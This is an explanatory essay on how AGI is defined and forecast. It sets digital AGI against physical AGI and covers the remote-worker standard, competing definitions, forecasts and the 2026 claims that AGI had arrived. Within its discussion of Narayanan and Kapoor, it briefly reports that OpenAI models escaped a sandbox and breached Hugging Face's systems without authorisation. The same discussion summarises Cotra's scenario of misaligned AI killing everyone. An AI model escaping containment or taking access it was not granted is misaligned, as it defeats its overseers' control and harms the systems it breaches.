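# Digital and physical artificial general intelligence: the remote-worker standard and when each could arrive

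## Why the definition of AGI turns on computer work and bodily work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence with abilities roughly as broad as a human's. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies say they intend to build it. There is much less agreement on what would count as AGI, particularly on whether it would need a body.

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI. A narrow system does one kind of task, sometimes far better than any person, but cannot apply that skill to other tasks. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association, gives translation, protein structure prediction and game play as examples. Generality also differs from skill. The science journalist George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman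 but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued on such grounds in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, since the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

No real system can do everything, though, so "general" always implies a range of tasks, which people rarely state. Two people can disagree about whether the same machine is general if one is thinking of everything a person can do at a screen and the other also includes bricklaying.

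### Where the term came from

This ambiguity is older than the term "AGI". *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1964 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good could limit his definition to intellectual activities because designing machines is one of them. Such a machine could design better machines, so his argument about runaway improvement did not depend on physical work. A year later Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would do "any work a man can do". He was wrong about the date, but his target was wider than Good's because it included physical work.

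The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was in use by 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared that self-replicating nanomachines and advanced AI would each let a country produce weapons almost without human labour, and that rivals would then race to arm. By advanced AGI he meant systems at least roughly as complex and fast as the human brain, which can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and which could take the place of a human mind at almost any stage of industrial or military work. He did not require these systems to be conscious or to have any competence that the job did not call for.

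Gubrud's examples include organising a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. A person can do some of this at a desk, but not fly the aircraft or keep the mine running. Gubrud wrote of replacing brains and assumed there would be machinery for the artificial brains to run, so he was not defining a robot. But he worried about a system of military production that runs by itself, with nobody left on the factory floor, and an AI that could only write reports about the factory could not bring that about.

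Few people noticed the paper at the time, and the term spread by another route, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years afterwards. He and Pennachin disliked the existing term "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive of a chess machine as good as Deep Blue, and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" a meaning to do with minds. The new name also recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. This association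 with mental ability may have helped to shift the term's focus away from mines and aircraft, although Goertzel does not claim so.

Over three decades, the example used to describe AGI has moved from mining to computer work. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which on its face includes a great deal of bodily work. The scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 grades systems on non-physical tasks. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by an organisation that measures what AI models can do, quotes Gubrud and then adopts a definition of AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports a 2026 interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the AGI he expected within a couple of years as able to do almost "any intellectual task of how you use your computer".

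### One word for two events

The distinction matters because machines are improving at desk work and bodily work at different rates. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. That is a long-run average. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a faster recent pace, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. These results show that AI is getting better at computer work, but benchmark tasks are tidier than jobs, so the results don't measure how much of anyone's work a machine could take over.

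Robots have improved too, but they started from a much lower level. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes machines that follow spoken instructions through cluttered rooms, the best of them with hands as dexterous as a human's. It still predicts that they will start with low-value, low-intensity work, because doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. So "AGI" can now refer to two events that may be many years apart.

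This has already caused confusion. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The society reviewed the tests that researchers have proposed and found no direct results for Astra on several of the abilities involved. One of the tests, the Wozniak Coffee Test, requires a machine to walk into an ordinary home it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. Astra's desktop scores help in judging Huang's claim if AGI means competence at a computer, but they are nearly irrelevant if it means being able to pass the coffee test.

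Two terms keep the events apart:

- **Digital AGI** is an AI system that could do essentially every job a person can do through a computer and an internet connection, as well as a competent professional and at no greater cost.
- **Physical AGI** is an AI system that, with robot bodies, could also do essentially every job that needs a human body, in places it has not seen before.

An accountant who works from home does work that a digital AGI would be able to do, because everything she receives and produces passes through the computer. She downloads bank statements, reconciles them with the ledger, writes to a client about a missing receipt, and remembers in March what the client told her in January. Replacing a plumber in an unfamiliar house would take physical AGI. An AI on a video call might diagnose the leak as well as the plumber does, but someone still has to find the stopcock, get a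 wrench behind the sink and feel that the corroded fitting is about to snap.

The word "also" in the definition of physical AGI means that such a system must be able to do everything digital AGI can do, so physical AGI cannot come first. A robot that was an excellent plumber but bad at bookkeeping would satisfy neither definition. A forecaster therefore cannot consistently give physical AGI a higher probability than digital AGI of arriving by the same date.

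Sexton (2025) notes in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* that some people regard embodiment, meaning a body that senses and acts, as a prerequisite of AGI. They may object to separating digital from physical AGI. As a claim about the word, their view settles little, because whether the accountant's work can be automated doesn't depend on what we call the system that does it. The view is more interesting as a prediction that AI cannot become reliable even at desk work until it has learned from a body. If that is right, digital AGI will have to wait for progress in robotics, and the gap between the two dates will be small.

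Progress in digital AGI could also narrow the gap. METR raises the possibility that non-physical AGI would lead to general-purpose robotics, especially if AI systems automate robotics research. Some digital ability already carries over to physical tasks. Astra was not designed for the physical world, but the Hindustan Times article reports that it can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. This is still far from being able to do a plumber's job.

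### Agents, and what it means to say that a system can do a job

A language model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. To do the accountant's work, it has to act, so developers turn it into an agent, a model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a file system or a desktop. Software called a scaffold connects the model to these tools. Typically, the scaffold gives the model the goal and the current state of the screen, the model proposes an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the work is finished or the model stops without finishing. The scaffold may also keep notes, so that a fact from step 3 is still available at step 300.

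The scaffold can greatly change a model's results. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal themselves, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society. A claim that a model can or cannot do some job is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold. Digital AGI, as defined above, is a property of the whole system, including the scaffold.

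Both definitions also concern capability, meaning what a system could do if someone deployed it, rather than adoption, meaning what people actually use it for. An AI might be able to do an auditor's work for years before firms adopt it, because the law still requires a human signature or because firms must first reorganise their records. When METR discusses what AGI would do to wages and jobs, it lists adoption rates and regulatory barriers separately from advances in capability. The phrase "at no greater cost" adds one economic condition, since a system that needed a million dollars of computing to do a week of bookkeeping would not replace a bookkeeper, but it does not require that any employer has made the switch.

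People who forecast AGI have not always distinguished digital AGI from physical AGI. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* discusses a paper titled *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. That probability is less striking given that the forecast required physical AGI deployed at scale, with human-level robot bodies available in mass quantities, at a cost below $25 an hour. Someone could accept the <1% estimate and still expect digital AGI before 2030.

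### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of AGI spreads probability over a range of dates, and a single year is only a summary of it. The usual summary is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. For a group, the reported median is normally the middle answer among the members. A median of 2050 leaves half of the probability on earlier dates, and the chance of AGI arriving before an earlier deadline depends on how much of that half falls before it.

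Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they assume something else is true. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a useful case to work through. The institute surveyed experts alongside superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Both groups put the chance that AGI, on the institute's definition, arrives before 2100 at about 80%. Supposing that it does arrive, the experts gave a 25% probability by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To remove the condition, multiply:

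P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t, given that it arrives before 2100)

This gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional probability reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if one draws a straight line between the two points. So the headline year moves by seven years or so, although no expert has changed their mind. (The sum is approximate, because multiplying the middle answers to two questions need not give the middle of the products.)

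Other conditions affect forecast dates more. Sentinel, a forecasting team, published a date of 2039 for artificial superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. That date is the median of the individual forecasters' medians, which ranged from 2028 to 2050. It is eleven years before the experts' date for AGI, even though superintelligence is more capable than AGI. Part of the explanation may be that the two groups disagree. But Sentinel's forecast also assumed that there would be no catastrophe and that neither governments nor developers would slow AI development. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect a later date than 2039.

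*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* warns that a group's forecast can change over time solely because different people are answering. It therefore follows individuals, and finds that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, researchers at the AI Futures Project, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, runs a much-quoted AGI question whose definition includes a robotics requirement. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, argues that this requirement makes the definition too strict, because robotics is lagging and an AI might be able to do remote jobs long before it qualifies. The review also considers the definition too lax, because it omits the ability to pursue a goal over a long period, so a system might qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A date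 from that question therefore can't be taken directly as a date for digital AGI or for physical AGI.

"Within a decade", counted from 2026, means by the end of 2036. The experts in the institute's survey reach a 25% chance of their version of AGI only after that date, and the arithmetic above puts their estimate for the end of 2036 below 20%. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where general-purpose robots make the beds, collect the laundry and hand cups of coffee to frail residents. Human staff still help people eat and notice when someone is low. This optimistic scenario still leaves some bodily work to people, so it falls short of physical AGI.

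## Competing definitions of AGI and what each requires

Definitions of AGI differ on more than whether it needs a body. Some define it by the work a system can do, others by the mental abilities behind that work or by how quickly the system learns. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly once defined it by profit. A system can therefore meet one definition and fall far short of another.

### Definitions based on work and money

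OpenAI's 2018 Charter, as quoted by METR, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention physical work, so whether it requires any depends on how much of the economy's work is physical and on how "most" is measured. Suppose that 40 of every 100 workers do everything on a computer and earn $75,000 a year each, while the other 60 do physical work and earn $30,000 each. An AI that outperformed all the computer workers would cover 62.5% of wages but only 40% of workers, so it would be AGI if "most" refers to pay but not if it refers to jobs.

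The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, gives a clearer definition. In February 2026, Forbes India reports, he told a summit in New Delhi that AGI means AI that can do 80% of all jobs with economic value, and he named farm workers and assembly-line workers alongside accountants, doctors and structural engineers. An AI confined to a computer couldn't meet this definition, because far more than a fifth of the world's jobs require physical work. Khosla expected AGI within two years. Yet most of what he went on to predict, such as the end of IT services by 2030 and entertainment videos without human creators, was digital and could happen without automating physical work.

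For a time, a definition of AGI also had financial consequences. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, receives a share of its revenue. Under terms Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, those payments would continue until an independent expert panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point or after 2030, whichever came first. METR cites a press report that the two companies had defined AGI as a system that generates $100 billion in profits. That definition requires no physical work and arguably no generality, since a narrow product can be very profitable.

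The AGI clause in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI no longer exists, The Decoder confirms. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI remained the same, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who collected the successive wordings. Two months later they rewrote the deal. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026). These terms depend on fixed dates instead of a declaration of AGI.

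### Definitions based on mental abilities

Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted a scale instead of a finish line. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sorted systems by generality and by performance. To count as general, a system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The performance levels, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare the system with people:

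- **Emerging:** about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult on most of the tasks.
- **Expert:** at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Virtuoso:** at the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

"Competent" is harder to reach than it sounds because AI systems are compared with skilled adults. On a translation task, a system has to match the median translator, who translates much better than the median person. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counts as a Virtuoso at one narrow task, while the chatbots of 2023 counted as Emerging AGI.

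*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues deliberately left physical abilities out of their requirements for AGI, though they accept that such abilities would make a system more general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out a different weakness in the Morris scale, which allows only two degrees of generality. A system that matches professionals at half of all desk tasks and one that matches them at nearly all might both cover "a wide range". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees instead, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task.

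Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, try to measure the abilities themselves. They call a system AGI if its abilities "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities from it and describe tasks that test each one. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. They published scores for two of OpenAI's models:

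| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
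| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but neither model scored anything for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could reach 90% and still forget everything it learned at work. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. The total also depends on the choice of equal weights, and graders could score the same system differently because people have to judge many of the tasks by hand.

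This definition excludes motor skills and touch. Its closest test of dexterity measures how quickly and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

Part of the reason is how Hendrycks and colleagues treat workarounds. Developers often compensate for a model's poor memory by giving it very long documents or connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these fixes "capability contortions" and argue that they hide a weakness that returns when a task depends on weeks of accumulated context. An employer would have no reason to object to a workaround that worked. The definition of digital AGI covers the model together with its scaffold, the tools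 and software built around it, so a system could in principle qualify even if Hendrycks and colleagues would mark down its memory.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure. With enough training data, a developer can buy a high level of skill at almost any fixed task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For a system that reaches a given level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is:

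intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the knowledge a system has before it starts the task, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from that practice. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, they would score the same on a test of skill, but the quick learner would score far higher on Chollet's measure. The formula doesn't require a body, though the same reasoning applies to a robot learning to use a new tool.

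ARC-AGI-3 applies this idea by using unfamiliar environments. The AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But Astra's score depended on the scaffold, especially at a low reasoning-effort setting. At that setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold, which let it keep only its own notes, and 98.0% with one that preserved its reasoning. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, would want to know more about what went into the system. He told Musser that a truly intelligent machine would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn better. In Chollet's terms, a model that has read much of the internet starts every new puzzle with enormous priors.

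### Definitions made of separate tests

The forecasting site Metaculus needs a definition of AGI that leaves little room for dispute, because someone must eventually judge the outcome. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the site's two AGI questions among its proposed tests. Both require a single system to pass every part, so a developer can't combine four specialist programs to qualify.

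For the "weakly general AI" question, the system has to:

- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages;
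- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

For the "first general AI system" question, the system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, in which participants can exchange text, images and audio;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many academic fields, with no field below 75%;
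- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS on the first attempt;
- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware.

The weak version requires no physical work, and the stronger one requires a single physical task, building the car. This is an odd requirement because an AI that could do every remote job would fail without a robot, while a robot that built the car perfectly might be unable to fix the plumbing in an unfamiliar home. Neither version tests long-term work, an omission that 80,000 Hours criticized.

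### Three imaginary systems

Three invented systems illustrate the disagreements. The Clerk outperforms professionals at every job a person can do on a laptop, but it can't control a robot. The Housekeeper can cook, clean, iron and do any other chore in any home, but it can't do office work. The Prover proves theorems that professional mathematicians can't prove and passes exams in most subjects, but it can't keep a job for a month because it doesn't retain what it learns there.

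| Definition | Is physical work required? | Clerk | Housekeeper | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Depends on what "most" counts | Yes by pay, perhaps; less likely by number of jobs | No | No |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No; perhaps Emerging |
| 100% score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Probably | No | No; at most 90% |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | No | Depends on how it learned the jobs | Doubtful, given its narrow range | Doubtful |
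| Khosla's 80% of jobs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | Probably | No | Probably |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Yes, one model car | No | No | No |
| $100 billion in profits (reported, no longer in force) | No | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |

The Clerk is a digital AGI, provided it costs no more than the people it could replace. It doesn't meet Khosla's definition or the criteria of the harder Metaculus question, so expecting digital AGI soon is consistent with betting against both. We can't apply Chollet's measure without knowing how the Clerk acquired its skills. If its developers trained it separately on each of a thousand occupations, it might be useless in a new one.

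The Prover probably meets the criteria of the weakly general question, even though it couldn't hold a job. Of the imaginary systems, it most resembles the models of the past few years, which do well on exams but have poor long-term memory. This helps explain why informed people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

The Housekeeper isn't AGI under any definition based on ability, although it might change daily life more than the Prover would. It isn't a physical AGI either, because it lacks office skills. It could pass only the profit test, which applies regardless of how a machine earns its money.

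### The claims that AGI has arrived

Brockman's claim came first, on 3 September 2026, when he briefed reporters on the release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he said the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" and that he personally believed OpenAI had reached it, but that he left users to decide for themselves. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI's official account announced benchmark results and didn't use the term "AGI".

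Three days later Huang made the claim without the hedge. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes his post, which credited more than 100,000 Nvidia chips with training Astra and promised 400,000 more. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and stood to sell the additional chips. A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, but it's a reason to want evidence, and Huang supplied none. Nor can Astra have been what first persuaded him. He had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*

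It's unclear which definition Brockman had in mind. The Next Web reports that he used the Charter's definition, but words it as "systems generally smarter than humans", which isn't the Charter's wording. If he meant the skill at computer work he had described in another interview that year, his claim was about something close to digital AGI and didn't cover physical work.

The AGI Society checked Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's time, noting first that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Much of the evidence it found was indirect. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain, it cited evidence from earlier GPT models. It also listed a test by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They chose ten very different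 tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

Astra's benchmark scores were uneven. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the society, it solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, but scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores look more like the Prover's than the Clerk's, although benchmarks can't show how long a system would last in a job. The society also cautioned against crediting Astra with the solution OpenAI had just proposed to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify the proof.

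ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, despite the near-perfect score on its test. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of general intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

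Marcus accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replies that Marcus had helped to write a definition, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, and then switched to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair, because a well-educated adult can't do everything on a list of extraordinary achievements, so failing such a list doesn't show that a system lacks human breadth. But it doesn't support Huang's claim, because he hadn't shown that Astra met the easier definition either.

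### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI, think this dispute matters less than it seems. *AGI is not a milestone*, their May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a milestone because nobody could doubt the explosion and it changed the world almost immediately. They argue that AGI will have neither property. If they are right, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

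Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is difficult to recognise. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply because researchers can't easily observe whether a model "truly understands". Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to train for the benchmark. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by its effects on the world, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it a "category error" to test for those in a laboratory. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients.

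Morris and colleagues had already offered an answer to the last point. They argued that a definition should concern a system's potential, because requiring deployment brings in what VentureBeat quotes them as calling "non-technical hurdles such as legal and social considerations". A law against AI-run drug trials, for example, has no bearing on whether an AI is capable of running one. This answers the charge of a category error, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point. They argue that laboratories can't reproduce the mess of real workplaces well enough to reveal what a system could do there, so evidence about potential would have to come from real work.

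Recent history also supports their view that AGI's arrival would be harder to recognize than the atomic bomb's. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced AGI in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the economist Tyler Cowen saw it in OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. The policy writer Dean Ball then said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition, and Huang has announced AGI twice.

Narayanan and Kapoor's next premise is that AGI would not quickly transform the economy. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, and governments had to change laws. They expect the same of AI. They also expect people to move into tasks that machines can't yet do as the value of automated work falls. The tasks that count as the Charter's "most economically valuable work" would therefore keep changing. In rivalry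 between states, they argue, AI knowledge leaks across borders within months, so the advantage goes to the country that uses AI best, whichever country builds AGI first.

Investors' response to Huang's claim fits this view. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the market didn't care. But this is weak evidence, since investors may have disbelieved him, or share prices may already have reflected the progress he was describing.

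On catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people grant by giving the system access and autonomy. They argue that people can decide to keep AI under supervision however capable it becomes, and that businesses will have good commercial reasons to do so. Later events have made this premise harder to defend. Axios reports that OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had granted them that access. The breach shows that a sufficiently capable system can gain power its developers meant to withhold, though one breach doesn't show that supervision must fail.

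Their last premise concerns self-improvement. Many people treat AGI as a milestone because they expect it to design better AI, which would in turn design even better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would accelerate progress without limit, since research also depends on computing power, money and slow real-world experiments. They concede they could be wrong and recommend early-warning systems. But they point out that either AGI or self-improvement could come without the other.

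The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor comes from Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, though she wasn't answering them directly. She agrees that "AGI" is too vague to be worth fighting over and proposes a milestone defined by its consequences. This is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings to house the chips. The milestone matters because misaligned AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not be reached within ten years.

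Cotra replies to the argument from slow adoption that adoption in one industry, AI itself, might be enough. AI companies face little regulation of how they do their own research, they like new technology, and they're already automating as much of that research as they can. She therefore doubts that legal or cultural obstacles would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years once the systems were capable enough. Hospitals and law firms could take decades to adopt AI without slowing the automation of AI research.

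In the Asterisk debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn a job's awkward cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast its effects can arrive. Cotra asked whether better systems might instead transfer what they learn in data-rich fields to fields where data is scarce. If they can, a sufficiently general system could be useful in a new workplace almost at once, and the historical comparison with electricity would be a poor guide to how fast AI's effects will arrive.

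Cotra's reply makes a good case that some capability thresholds matter, but not that AGI is a single milestone. Her self-sufficient population needs robots that can maintain an industrial economy, so digital AGI alone would fall well short of that threshold. Digital AGI could still matter earlier, because much AI research is computer work. Narrower thresholds can already affect decisions. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after concluding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the level it had labelled "critical", and it didn't have to settle whether Astra was AGI first.

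## The remote-worker standard, stated exactly

The remote-worker standard counts a system as digital AGI when it could replace human workers in nearly all fully remote jobs, meaning jobs in which a person can do every essential task from home with a computer and an internet connection. An employer can apply this test without a theory of intelligence. But "replace" and "nearly all" are imprecise, and people who have used the standard have interpreted them differently.

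### How the standard developed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was using a remote coworker as his standard for AGI by 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*. He said AGI could do "anything that you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing just behind a computer". That included learning to be a doctor or a very competent programmer, so an AGI would have to be able to learn a new occupation.

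In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written debate on the web forum LessWrong, Habryka asked three forecasters in what year AI systems would "be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". He took the wording from a slide deck by Ajeya Cotra, one of the three. The others were Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch. Their median answers ranged from 4 to 40 years away. Because all three were answering the same question, different definitions can't explain much of that gap.

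The 99% threshold is more demanding than it looks. A commenter on *AI Timelines* argued that the AI would have to complete software projects that take a skilled engineer a week. Such projects may make up less than 1% of remote work, but jobs that need at least that much ability surely make up more than 1%, so an AI that couldn't complete the projects would fall short of 99%.

Habryka also pointed readers to t-AGI, a scale devised by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A person can tell whether a sentence is grammatical in a second, diagnose a patient in an hour, and supervise a large project in a month. A one-year AGI would have to beat people at practically everything, because almost any longer project can be split into parts that take a year or less. Unlike a yes-or-no question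 about jobs, the scale can describe a system that is excellent at hour-long tasks but poor at month-long ones.

The phrase "drop-in remote worker" is associated with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he described an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a human hire, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and can spend weeks completing a big project alone. He thought GPT-4 lacked knowledge of the company, the ability to use a computer as a person does, and the ability to think for long. He equated human thought with about 100 tokens (fragments of words) a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week, and judged that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently.

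Aschenbrenner's economic argument depends on the remote worker being "drop-in". A firm gets much out of a weaker model only after rebuilding its workflows around it, which is slow. A drop-in worker needs no rebuilding. It might arrive before firms had finished adapting to weaker models, and the economic value of AI would then jump. He also described AGI in two ways that aren't equivalent. One was a system that could automate basically all jobs that people could do remotely, and the other was a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The second covers only one occupation, but he thought it would be enough because automated researchers could solve whatever problems remained.

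Daniel Reeves borrowed Aschenbrenner's phrase for a market on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts. He wanted to predict human-level intelligence "mentally, not physically", so he dropped the robotics requirement from Metaculus' definition of AGI. He also didn't want a system to qualify on a technicality. He appears to have written a comment suggesting a simple criterion, whether bosses hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI to humans, setting aside legal and public-relations reasons for hiring a person. Employers weigh quality, price and reliability together, so this criterion wouldn't need a separate threshold for each. As of September 2025, Reeves hadn't settled on a definition and was telling visitors not to trade.

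Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, has a similar rule of thumb. Business Today's *End of work-from-home?* (2025) reports him as saying that a job is "potentially at risk" if a person can do it remotely over the internet with just a computer. This rule identifies exposed jobs rather than defining AGI. Legg uses the term "minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he proposed testing for it in two stages. The agent would first have to match typical human performance on every one of perhaps thousands of tasks. A team with permission to inspect the agent's inner workings would then spend a month or two looking for any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the agent can't, and finding even one would disqualify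 it.

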